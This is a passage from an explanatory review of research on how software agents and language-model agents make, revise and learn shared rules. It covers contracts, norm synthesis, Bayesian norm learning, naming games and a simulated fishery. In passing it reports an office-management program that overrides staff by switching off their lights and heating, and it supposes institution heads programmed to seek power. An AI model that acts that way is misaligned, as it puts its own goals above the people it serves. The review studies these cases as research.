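People who choose their own rules can object to an unfair one, but a program can't judge fairness unless someone supplies a standard. Pitt and Diaconescu describe a later simulation by Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth that drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's list of grounds for a fair claim, such as need, effort and equality. For each ground that applied, the software ranked the agents asking for a share. It combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points for each place, and the agents decided how much weight to give each ground.

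A single allocation could be very unequal, but the shares evened out over time, and the results were fairer than those of a queue, rationing or a random draw. The designers supplied the possible grounds, as they had supplied the menu of rules in the earlier work, and the agents decided only how much weight to give each one. Ranking by need also has a familiar weakness, since an agent, like Ruth, may overstate its need.

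### Contracts in place of discussion

Holding a vote at every step takes time, and simple implementations of the Event Calculus proved too slow for simulations with many agents or long histories. Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024), in *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, looked for a less time-consuming way for agents to govern themselves. In their Megabike scenario, groups of agents ride shared bicycles around a grid, collecting boxes of energy and avoiding a threat. A rider who lets the others pedal saves energy, but if everyone does this, the bike stops and its riders are lost. Riders can tell that somebody has pedalled too little, but they cannot see how hard the others are pedalling, so they need an audit to find out who it was.

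Each group negotiates its membership and rules at the start of an iteration, which can last 100 rounds. In every round, it has to choose a box, steer, share out any energy it wins, and decide whether to admit or expel anyone. Discussing these five kinds of decision every round could take 50,000 discussions over 100 iterations. Scott and colleagues propose that the riders instead agree on a social contract at the start of each iteration, which would take 100 negotiations. The contract is a set of numerical rules that exclude most options in advance.

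For example, the riders might agree that a box must be within 100 units and that its payoff must be at least 1.5 times its distance. If d is the distance and p the payoff, both rules fit in one matrix:

[1, 0, −100; 1.5, −1, 0] × [d; p; 1] ≤ 0

The first row gives d − 100 ≤ 0 and the second gives 1.5d − p ≤ 0. Suppose the bike has three boxes to choose from:

| Box | Distance | Payoff | d − 100 | 1.5d − p | Allowed? |
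|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | −20 | 20 | No |
| B | 60 | 95 | −40 | −5 | Yes |
| C | 120 | 200 | 20 | −20 | No |

Only B passes both tests, so the riders have nothing left to discuss. They can change the rule by changing a number. A server applies the rules, which saves the agents work and stops them from misapplying rules for their own benefit. The server also becomes a central part of the institution that every rider has to trust.

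Scott and colleagues tested how much agents benefit from being able to change a rule. A hundred agents began with a rule that they could consider only boxes within 1,000 units. In some runs, agents who were low on energy proposed widening this limit by 5%, and the others proposed narrowing it by 5%. With no boxes, agents survived for about 20 rounds whether or not they could change the rule. With 2.5 boxes per agent, they survived for about 80 rounds if they could change it and about 40 if they could not. The agents had used up the nearby boxes, and those with a fixed limit could not consider any farther away. A wider fixed limit might have closed much of the gap.

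The researchers did not compare contracts with discussion directly. They planned to do so by counting how many riders left their bikes or were thrown off under each system. Until someone runs that test, the case for contracts depends on their speed and on the assumption that riders would have reached roughly the same decisions by talking.

This assumption is least plausible when something unexpected happens. The matrix above covers distance and payoff. If a rider discovers that some boxes are traps, she could tell the others in a discussion, but she can't express it by changing the existing numbers, so someone has to add a new input.

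### From simulations to mixed groups

Some of this research has since moved towards tools for people. Scott and Pitt (2025), in *A Full-Stack Platform Architecture for Self-Organised Social Coordination*, present open-source software that communities can use to build and run their own platforms instead of depending on a large company's. They demonstrate it with one platform for regular sports meetings and another for group study.

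*Self-governing systems* (2025) extends the approach to groups of people and AI systems that set their rules together. In one example, a program that manages an office turns off the lights and heating to save energy, while the staff keep turning them back on. The staff and the program would need a procedure for settling this. The paper argues that human values should take priority for as long as AI systems are not persons. It also warns that a few members tend to take over any organisation, however democratic it was at the start. In the simulated institutions of 2012, a single agent, the head, ran the votes, allocated the resource, punished offenders and heard their appeals, so the institutions would have been exposed to this danger if their heads had been programmed to seek power.

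*Self-governing systems* does not assume that members share all their values. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats the absence of shared values as the main gap in applying Ostrom's principles to AI agents. Ostrom studied communities whose members already shared stable values, so she did not need to specify how a group maintains them. An internet-wide society of agents would have to produce shared values, keep checking for them, and certify what each agent can do. The paper recommends adding institutions for these purposes and keeping Ostrom's principles for enforcement and collective decisions.

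*AgentCity* (April 2026) proposes that human adjudicators set basic norms for all the agents in such a society, and that the agents negotiate further rules for each joint task. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, would enforce the resulting rules automatically, so no agent would hold the enforcement powers that Pitt and colleagues gave to the head. The design was still unproven when the paper appeared, with a table of results marked as pending.

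## Software agents that request changes to the rules

In Pitt and colleagues' institutions, members could switch between a queue and rationing, but they could not get a rule that the programmer had not listed. In 2020, Morris-Martin and colleagues proposed a framework in which any agent can request a new rule, or a change to an old one, while the system is running. Specialised agents then try to draft it. In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (2023), Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues built a small version and tested it on programs that move between rooms in a simulated building.

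One reason to let ordinary agents help change the rules, as Ostrom's third principle recommends, is that an agent in a bad situation may notice it long before an outside observer does. Another is that most existing methods changed norms only to serve the system as a whole, even when this stopped individual agents from reaching their own goals. An agent with no way to object could only put up with the rules or leave.

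### From a request to a new rule

Each ordinary agent gets a synthesiser, a drafting agent that knows the current rules and watches the agents assigned to it. It does not see what other synthesisers' agents do. A request goes through six steps:

1. The agent tells its synthesiser what it tried to do, what happened, what it expected and why.
2. The synthesiser turns down requests that a rule change could not or should not solve, and deals with the rest one at a time.
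3. It drafts a revision.
4. Every other synthesiser checks whether its own agents could carry out the same action under the draft, and votes accordingly.
5. If a majority approves, the draft goes to an agent called the "Oracle", which compares it with a list of revisions it will not accept.
6. If the Oracle approves, the revised rules replace the old ones and the agents hear about the change.

In the 2020 framework, synthesisers were to defend their drafts on a discussion board and amend them in response to criticism, whereas the 2023 version has only the vote.

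### How a program revises a rule

The synthesisers draft rule changes using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program starts with a set of rules, some of which it may change, and examples of facts that should or should not follow from them. It searches for changes that make the rules agree with the examples. Morris-Martin and colleagues used the program XHAIL and wrote their rules in InstAL, a language that builds on the Event Calculus.

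The examples come from a record of the state the system was in when the agent acted, up to three states before it and up to three after it.

One of the rules in the experiments penalises the first agent to enter a room. In simplified notation:

earlyBird(P, L) ← occupants(L) = 1 ∧ inRoom(P, L)

Agent P commits an "early bird" violation in room L if the room has one occupant and P is in it. De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, shows how the software prepares this rule for revision. It puts a switch on each condition and adds a new condition at the end:

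earlyBird(P, L) ← occupants(L) = 1 ∧ inRoom(P, L) ∧ ¬exception(P, L)

XHAIL can now make the rule apply more often by switching off either of the original conditions, or less often by adding exceptions. If the exceptions cover every case, the rule never applies, and the software deletes it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose agent A has to explore two rooms and is the first to enter Room 1. It becomes the only occupant and gets an early-bird violation. It leaves the room and sends a request to its synthesiser, reporting that it entered Room 1, got a violation, and had expected to be in the room without one.

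The synthesiser turns this into an example for XHAIL, which states that there should be no early-bird violation after A enters. Switching off a condition would not help, because the rule would still apply to A, so XHAIL has to add an exception. Nothing in the record suggests limiting the exception to certain rooms or times, so XHAIL exempts every case, and the draft deletes the rule.

The other synthesisers check that their agents could enter a room under the draft and vote for it. The Oracle finds that the deletion conflicts with nothing on its list and approves it. A then goes back into Room 1 without a violation and can finish exploring.

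The experiments used only two synthesisers, so the majority vote came down to the opinion of the one that had not written the draft.

### The four experiments

Each experiment had eight ordinary agents and eight runs. The researchers planted a different fault in the rules each time.

| Fault | Repair needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room gets a violation | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
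| No rule records that an agent is in a room after it arrives | Add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| An overfull room counts as a violation even during a meeting | Add an exception for meetings | 8 of 8 |
| The early-bird rule again, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the early-bird rule and the impossible condition | 8 of 8 |

In the fourth experiment, the second faulty rule was meant to end an agent's permission to enter a room once it was inside. The researchers added the condition that the agent must already have permission to leave, which an agent on its way in never has. Agents inside a room therefore kept their permission to enter it. The researchers also adjusted the agents so that the first one into a room would notice both faults and report them together.

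Some drafts in the third experiment deleted the capacity rule instead of adding an exception. If a synthesiser has seen only an example of a crowded meeting, deleting the rule fits that example as well as adding an exception does. To distinguish the two repairs, it also needs an example of a room that was overfull without a meeting, which should still count as a violation. The Oracle rejected the deletions, the agents tried again, and in every run at least one later draft contained the right exception.

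The vote did not stop these deletions. Synthesisers check only whether their own agents can carry out the action, and an agent can enter a room more easily if there is no occupancy limit. Such a vote can catch a revision that hinders some agent, but it does little to protect safety rules.

Eight runs are too few to say much about the success rates. The fourth experiment included the same deletion as the first, yet none of its runs failed.

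### Why some requests failed

Gaps in a synthesiser's record caused all five failed runs. Apart from general facts about the building, a synthesiser records only its own agents, and only at the moments when one of them acts. To find out what an action did, it has to compare the state in which the agent acted with the next state. If another synthesiser's agent acts next, the record has a gap there, and XHAIL lacks the examples it needs. In the two failed runs with the early-bird rule, XHAIL found no solution. In the three with the missing rule, some searches never finished, and the researchers had to stop them by hand.

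This could become a bigger problem with more synthesisers. Suppose one agent, chosen at random, acts at each step, and each synthesiser is responsible for an equal share of the agents. With two synthesisers, the record includes the next state half the time, so after four similar requests there is a 94% chance that at least one record included it. With ten synthesisers, the record includes the next state one time in ten, and it takes 22 requests to reach a 90% chance.

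Morris-Martin and colleagues expect that a problem in a running system will very likely recur, which gives the synthesisers another chance. This expectation is reasonable for a penalty on every early arrival, but it would offer little reassurance after a rare accident.

In the first attempt, the synthesiser received a complete record of what every agent did. The revisions were mostly the same as with a partial record, but the search was considerably slower because XHAIL had to consider many facts unrelated to the request. A partial record leaves out most of those facts, but occasionally also leaves out one that the synthesiser needs. Since all the synthesisers can communicate, one could perhaps request only the missing state from another, but the tested version had no such step.

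### What the designers decided in advance

People had to mark which rules XHAIL could change. Without these limits, XHAIL can search for a very long time or stop responding. The software also restricted XHAIL to facts that appear in rules connected with the agent's action. Marking the right rules was easy here because the researchers had planted the faults themselves. On the lake, a designer might mark the limit on fishing days as revisable but not think to mark the rules for the boat sheds. If the fault lay in the boat shed rules, no request could then lead to the right repair.

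The agents were also unusually easy to govern. They always obeyed the rules, and they took any violation as a sign that the rules were at fault. A fisher in Alanya who reasoned this way would, if reprimanded for taking someone else's site, ask the cooperative to abolish the rotation. None of the agents exaggerated a problem, as Ruth might, or asked for a change to gain an advantage. Because the agents had to obey, the tests also could not show whether agents would choose to follow a new rule.

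The Oracle is the most central part of the design. In the 2020 framework, it can observe the whole system, and a human may have to confirm its decisions. Morris-Martin and colleagues warned that the human and the system might understand the system's goals differently, and might then need another procedure to resolve the difference.

In the 2023 version, the Oracle only checks its list. Somebody therefore had to foresee that deleting the capacity rule would be a mistake, and a harmful revision that nobody foresaw would pass. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a learning agent or a higher-level institution could write the list in future. Whoever writes it can veto a revision even if a majority of synthesisers supports it.

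### Earlier systems for writing norms

Most earlier systems relied on a single drafter. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents one called IRON, which monitors cars driving through a simulated junction. Each car sees only the spaces to its left, in front and to its right. When two cars collide, IRON examines the situation just before the collision and writes a norm to prevent it, such as requiring any car that sees the same thing to stop.

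It then scores every norm on two measures. A norm is effective if obeying it seldom leads to a collision, and necessary if breaking it often does. At each step, IRON moves the score for necessity towards

r = 2h/(2h + s),

where h is the number of violations that led to a collision and s is the number that did not. If cars broke a norm ten times and three of those violations led to a collision, r would be 6/13, or about 0.46. IRON drops norms whose scores stay very low, or replaces them with more specific ones.

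IRON therefore learns from agents breaking norms, which the agents in the rooms never did. It settled on a stable set of norms in all 100 runs when cars broke the norms 30% of the time, and still did when they broke them half the time. It could not find a stable set when they broke them more than 80% of the time.

In a typical run, IRON tried 16 norms and ended up with four, one of which was to give way to cars from the left. Cars following these norms took an average of 27 steps to reach their destinations, compared with 46 under traffic lights. A single observer can evidently write good traffic rules without consulting anyone, if someone tells it what counts as a collision. But drivers have no way to object if the rules keep them from crashing but always make them wait.

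*Silk*, by Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, studies systems whose members come and go. A central mechanism, SILK, monitors the agents and recommends norms, which the agents can ignore. *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, 2016) tests two frameworks for such systems on a simulated junction, and norms that resolved conflicts emerged in both. Riad and Golpayegani's system gives more weight to individual agents. It chooses norms by a formula that combines the agents' objectives with those of the system, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

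The idea for the synthesisers came from a decentralised system that Campos and colleagues published in 2013. Their "assistants" each watch a group of agents and propose regulations when they notice a problem, starting with solutions to similar past cases. All the assistants vote on each regulation. Morris-Martin (2020), in *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis*, kept the groups and the voting but had the synthesisers wait for a request before acting.

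Two other systems let every agent draft rules. In Riveret and colleagues' system, each agent submits a norm based on its own experience, the most common submission becomes a motion, and all the agents vote on it. Ghorbani and Bravo's system adopts the most popular of the strategies that agents submit. Both systems give ordinary agents more power than they have in the rooms, where they can't draft rules or vote on them.

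However, every agent must then be able to write a norm, and both systems favour problems that many agents share. The early-bird rule affected at most two agents at a time, so a proposal to abolish it might never have been the most common. In the rooms, a single complaint was enough to start a revision.

### Why writing norms is hard for a computer

Even a small system has a great many possible norms. IRON's cars saw three spaces, each with six possible descriptions, which allowed 216 norms and more than 10^65 sets of norms. A search through that many options can still be fast if there is a shortcut, but Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, proved a result that makes a general shortcut unlikely.

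In one example, lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. A norm against crashing would not help, since drivers do not directly control whether they crash. The rule-maker has records of past journeys, each labelled "good" or "bad". The records show when a vehicle was on the steep stretch, whether it was a lorry, and whether it was going faster than 15 miles an hour. The rule-maker must find a norm that every bad journey violates and no good journey violates. One such norm requires a lorry on the steep stretch to stay at or below 15 miles an hour until it leaves.

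Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed norm against the records, but a method that always found the answer quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into a problem about norms. 3SAT asks whether a set of statements such as "x or y or not z" can all be true together. In the norm version, a prohibition lapses when certain states occur, and choosing those states amounts to choosing which of x, y and z are true. Each statement becomes a good journey, which complies with the norm only if at least one part of the statement is true.

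The problem is also NP-complete if the rule-maker may use several norms, or if it must find a small enough change to an existing norm. The second task is similar to what a synthesiser does, although XHAIL has more information. Its examples identify the fact that should not have occurred, such as the early-bird violation, while a "bad" label on a journey doesn't show what went wrong.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones may be easy. But in a larger system, a synthesiser may not have time to consider every possible norm. It may have to use short records, change only a few rules, or accept a norm that fits most of the evidence. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest testing a limited number of candidates and choosing the most accurate one. Whoever sets such limits also determines which rules the agents can get. A central rule-maker would face the same difficulty, because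 the result holds even when the rule-maker has every record.

### Later work

Morris Martin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems*, presents the same system as a step towards agents that govern themselves. In a November 2025 talk, De Vos still used the early-bird rule to explain the system and listed self-governance as future work.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, consider groups of people and the software that acts for them. In their account, an organisation revises norms from the top down, while its members reconsider their own values from the bottom up. They would like members to test a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why, so that the organisation can learn from the violation. They leave open how to generate possible revisions and choose between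 them fairly.

Agents built on language models can now write a rule in plain English, which the 2020 framework did not require of ordinary agents. But they may still know only their own part of the system's history.

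## Shared norms that form without proposals or votes

Suppose a fourth fisher, Nadia, moves to the lake and nobody tells her the rules. After a few weeks she notices that no boats go out on Sundays. The others may have a rule against it, or they may stay in because the fish buyer doesn't come on Mondays. If Nadia decides it is a rule and stays ashore too, the next newcomer will see one more boat tied up on Sundays. A norm can spread, or even begin, this way without anyone requesting, drafting or approving it.

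### Assuming that there are rules to find

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that reason roughly as Nadia does. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests, so when one of them passes up an obvious gain, a norm may be the reason. The agent also assumes that all the others know the norms, which is much easier than working out what each of them believes about the norms.

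The setting is a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game proceeds in steps. At each step, the world is in some state and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the chances of each possible next state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add a list of candidate norms, each of which classifies any course of behaviour as compliance or violation. They also give each agent a starting belief about how likely everyone is to follow each norm nearly all the time, and a cost for breaking a norm, which it bears even if nobody punishes it. Agent i's reward becomes

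R′_i = R_i − Σ_ν P_i(ν)·C_i(ν)·ν(h),

where R_i is its ordinary reward, P_i(ν) is its current belief in norm ν, and C_i(ν) is the cost of breaking ν. The last term, ν(h), is 1 if the agent's behaviour h violates the norm and 0 if it complies. An agent that is half convinced of a norm therefore counts half the cost of breaking it. Computing this over every possible set of norms would take too long, so in the experiments the agents either obeyed any norm they believed in with at least 95% confidence, or picked norms at random according to their beliefs and obeyed those for a while.

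### One step of the calculation

In the experiments, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". There are 68 candidate norms, and an agent starts out giving each a probability of 0.05. After seeing another agent take action a, it updates its belief in each norm separately by Bayes' rule:

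P(ν | a) = P(a | ν)·P(ν) / [P(a | ν)·P(ν) + P(a | no norm)·(1 − P(ν))].

To find P(a | ν), the observer calculates how valuable each action would be to someone who knew the norm. It assumes that people choose an action of value Q with probability proportional to e^Q, so they usually pick the better one.

Suppose an agent is standing next to an apple on a neighbour's land, and the candidate norm forbids taking it. An apple is worth 1 and breaking a norm costs 1. (The small cost of moving and any later rewards are left out here.) Without the norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the norm, both actions are worth 0, so it walks past with probability 0.5. If the observer sees it walk past, its belief in the norm rises to

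0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09.

Ten such observations in a row would raise the belief from 5% to above the 95% threshold. If the agent had taken the apple instead, the belief would have fallen to about 3.5%.

### Passing norms on to newcomers

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan first put one learner among three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error learning methods had needed millions. By the end, it had found 83% of the norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real.

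Some of the false norms were near-duplicates. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% dirty, and because the learner judged each norm separately, it accepted both. Others came from mistaking a coincidence for a rule. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. The learner also doubted a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. Its average belief in that rule was only 0.4.

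In a second experiment, older agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. Six agents lived at a time, two in each role, and three of the first six already knew the norms. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived across generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations such as cleaning the river did not survive reliably even when agents lived for 600. A young cleaner could learn the duty only from the one other cleaner, and agents reconsidered which norms to obey every ten steps, so a cleaner might give up on the way to the river, leaving less for the next generation to see. Eventually, even agents who had once followed the obligations forgot them.

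The apple-pickers collected more apples and turned fewer fields into desert with norms than without them, mostly because of the duties to clean the river. The rule against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the apples left uneaten offset the gains from regrowth.

### Norms from nothing

In the last experiment, three learners began with no experienced agents to copy. Each assigned every norm a 5% probability and tried out a few at random for 15 steps at a time. When one learner happened to obey a norm, the others took this as evidence for it and became more likely to obey it. Over 300 steps, the group agreed on several norms.

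Many of these norms were useless. One of the most common required egalitarians to clean a dirty river, which helps everyone, but another banned agents from moving when the river was very dirty. Each appeared in about eight of the 13 runs. The paper prints the figure as "0.61%", which must mean the fraction 0.61, since one run out of 13 is already about 8%. In about six runs, the agents agreed not to move while facing east.

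A norm like this can last, even when it does no good, because agents lose something by breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a set of norms is guaranteed to be stable if the agents are confident enough in it and lose enough by violating it. They expect agents that think harder about which norms to obey to end up with better ones. Their agents saw everything the others did and could infer only norms on the list. On the lake, Nadia would have to guess at Tomas's catch, and she could not learn a rule about waste from the boat sheds however long she watched.

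### Norms that no one gains by breaking

Agents with no built-in reluctance to break norms will keep only the norms that benefit them. Evolutionary game theory describes which norms those are. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, anyone who switches to a different norm does worse. It is also stable if switchers do as well as followers when interacting with followers, but worse than followers when interacting with other switchers.

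*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* applies this to cars at a simulated junction. Two cars are about to cross paths, one coming from the left and one from the right. A car gets 0 if it crashes, 0.7 if it stops safely, and 1 if it drives on safely. Suppose half of the cars never give way and the other half give way to cars from the right.

| | When it is the left car | When it is the right car | Average |
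|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives way to the right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The average over all cars is 0.425. A norm followed by a share F of the cars, with an average payoff f, then changes its share to

F + F·(f − 0.425).

The share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50% to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59%, and keeps growing. Once everyone gives way to the right, a driver who gives way to the left will crash when she is the left car and stop for no reason when she is the right car. But giving way to the left would be just as stable if everyone did it. The cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of 1,000 simulations and to the left in 51%.

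A stable norm can still be bad. When the researchers made stopping safely worth as much as driving on, the cars adopted norms under which everyone always gave way, so they avoided crashes but never reached their destinations.

The concept also becomes weaker when agents face many situations. The simulations counted any difference in the traffic that two cars could see ahead of them as a new game. This produced 64 games, including 12 in which exactly one of the two cars should stop. A set of norms counts as stable if each norm is stable in its own game, even if the norms do not fit together. Drivers might give way to the right when no third car is in view ahead and to the left when one is. If the 12 choices were independent, all of them would match in only about one in 2,000 runs. The definition also does not account for what happens to a car that is in two games at once and has to give way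 in both.

The process was only partly decentralised. A central program monitored the junction, identified the games, wrote the possible norms and gave them to the cars. The cars' experience determined only which norms spread. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot produce norms that serve the group but not the individual driver, and they planned to add sanctions for that purpose.

### Why the first few encounters matter

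Sanctions often need several people to act together, and each of them may be unsure whether the others care. Zdybel's *Spontaneous norms among heterogeneous agents* models two buyers who deal with a series of sellers. Each seller lets one of the buyers down, for example by delivering late. The buyers can force the seller to put it right only if both act, and each buyer who acts loses c whether or not it works. Neither buyer knows which failings the other minds.

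Let p be the chance that a given deal involves a late delivery, g the average gain to each buyer from having one put right, and δ the weight that a buyer gives to the next deal relative to the current one. If each expects the other to return the favour, a buyer who minds late deliveries will act when she thinks the probability that the other also minds them is above

β* = (1 − δ)c / [δp(g − c)].

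With c = 1, g = 2, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, β* is about 0.26. If the other buyer's belief is too low for him to join in, she can still act alone the first time to show that she minds. Zdybel calls this norm entrepreneurship. It wastes the first attempt, so she needs a higher belief, above about 0.39.

Suppose Ruth and Tomas buy fuel for their boats and both hate late deliveries.

| Ruth's belief that Tomas minds | Tomas's belief that Ruth minds | First late delivery | Later ones |
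|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Both act | Both act |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Ruth acts alone and fails | Both act |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither acts | Neither acts |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Neither acts | Neither acts |

In the last two rows, the buyers put up with late deliveries forever, although both would gain from a norm against them. Since neither ever acts, neither learns anything that would change their mind. The content of the norms therefore depends on the buyers' initial beliefs about each other. Zdybel calls the first occurrences of each failing the formative phase. Rare failings are the most likely to go unpunished. If only one delivery in 20 were late, β* would be above 1, and no belief would be strong enough to make either buyer act.

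Zdybel expects small random shocks to people's beliefs to add norms over time, and large ones to destroy existing norms. The buyers in the model cannot talk to each other. If they could, Ruth could ask Tomas whether he minds. He would have no reason to lie, because a buyer who doesn't mind gains nothing by pretending to, so a single meeting could achieve what years of watching each other would not.

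### When agents prefer different norms

Ruth and Tomas wanted the same norm. Suppose instead that they prefer different harbours, but a lorry will collect their fish only if they both land it at the same one. Ruth's payoff is listed first.

| | Tomas lands in the north | Tomas lands in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth lands in the north | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth lands in the south | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The north gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4. The south is better for the worse-off agent, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin each day would give the agents averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another well-known standard of fairness. Each choice follows a respectable principle. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this game to show how agents who all want to cooperate can fail because they follow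 different principles, which it calls normative disagreement.

In one experiment, learning programs were trained in pairs and then matched with programs from other pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched programs cooperated. In the harbour game, different pairs settled on different outcomes during training, even without being given a principle to follow. Programs worked well with their training partners but often ended up with nothing when matched with programs from other pairs.

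The problem was worse in a game where agents collect coins on a grid and can punish each other. An agent that aimed for the highest total sometimes saw its partner pursue a more equal split, took this for cheating, and punished the partner. These pairs scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two principles. When the players swapped principles, they scored 0.92, presumably because each then followed the principle that favoured the other.

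The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If its partner seems to be following another principle in the set, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles in its set. The score of 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only one player was adaptive, and to 0.91 when only the other player was or both were. In the harbour game, coordination failed only when the two players' sets shared no principle.

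But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Tomas accepts either harbour and Ruth accepts only the north, they will always land in the north. Stastny and colleagues show that in such games, any policy that cooperates successfully with holders of many different principles gives some of them a reason to insist on their own. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs, which they needed to tell disagreement from cheating. On the lake, if Tomas goes out on a fifth day, the others cannot easily tell whether he is breaking the rule or thinks people in debt should get an extra day.

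### Conventions among language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether populations of language models form conventions on their own. Most use a version of the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each picks a name from a short list. Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) notes that agents in its version have no incentive to bring the whole population into agreement.

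Populations of agents usually come to share a norm even without proposals or votes. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every language model that reached agreement did so faster than the standard mathematical model of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest was 28 times as fast and the slowest twice as fast, though the slowest reached agreement in only two of three runs. Agreement was also easy to overturn. In one run, six of the 24 agents began to insist on a different convention from the one they all shared, and after 162 interactions everyone had switched to it.

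Testing agents one at a time may not reveal what a group will do. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) describes experiments in which populations favoured some names over others even when the individual agents had no initial preference. The reply disputes critics' argument that the models might only be repeating material about such games from their training data.

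In mixed populations, some agents have far more influence than others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed weaker and stronger models from the same family. In all seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. Models tend to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently, which leads the others to adopt their names. Even without a leader or a vote, whoever supplies a group's strongest model may largely determine its conventions.

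### Learning a hidden norm

A choice of name is only a convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses "norm" in a narrower sense, for behaviour that people enforce with sanctions. To learn a norm of this kind, a newcomer has to notice what people disapprove of as well as what they do.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out an unstated norm and then follow it. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where five to nine other agents follow a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. The test includes 50 norms, and the shortest route in every task breaks the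 one in force.

| | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% |

The models could follow the norms well enough once they knew them, but they had trouble discovering them, mainly because they learned little from others. Their beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw another agent get a red X, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed it had to keep its distance from agents in other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it received a red X itself.

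The apple-pickers learned from the evidence that these models made little use of, but their task was easier because they started with a list that included every real norm, while a language model has to generate the possibilities itself. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on norms it had not seen in training rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

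## Language-model agents that write laws for a shared fishery

Language models often fail to work out unwritten norms, but they can write their own rules in plain English or computer code. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five language-model agents in a simulated fishery and let them pass laws that the software enforced.

The laws seemed to help when there were plenty of fish. When there were too few, the agents often proposed removing some members so that the rest could eat, but nearly always voted these proposals down.

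### A fishery without laws

The simulation builds on GovSim, a shared fishery that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all run by the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. The group can take 50 tons a month forever, but it has to agree on how to share them.

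The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, counting two equivalent scenarios with a pasture and a polluted river. Overuse rose by about 22% when the agents could not talk to each other. Their agreements were not binding, however, and the survival rate fell to 33% when a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined an established group.

Newer models manage this kind of lake better, as long as the agents are equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested a similar lake with four agents. GPT-5 and four of the other five models in the main results sustained the fishery in every run. When one agent could act last and take everything that remained, the fishery collapsed in every GPT-5 run, after about four rounds on average.

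*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long. The leader's agenda was only advice, and each agent decided how much to catch.

### From discussion to law

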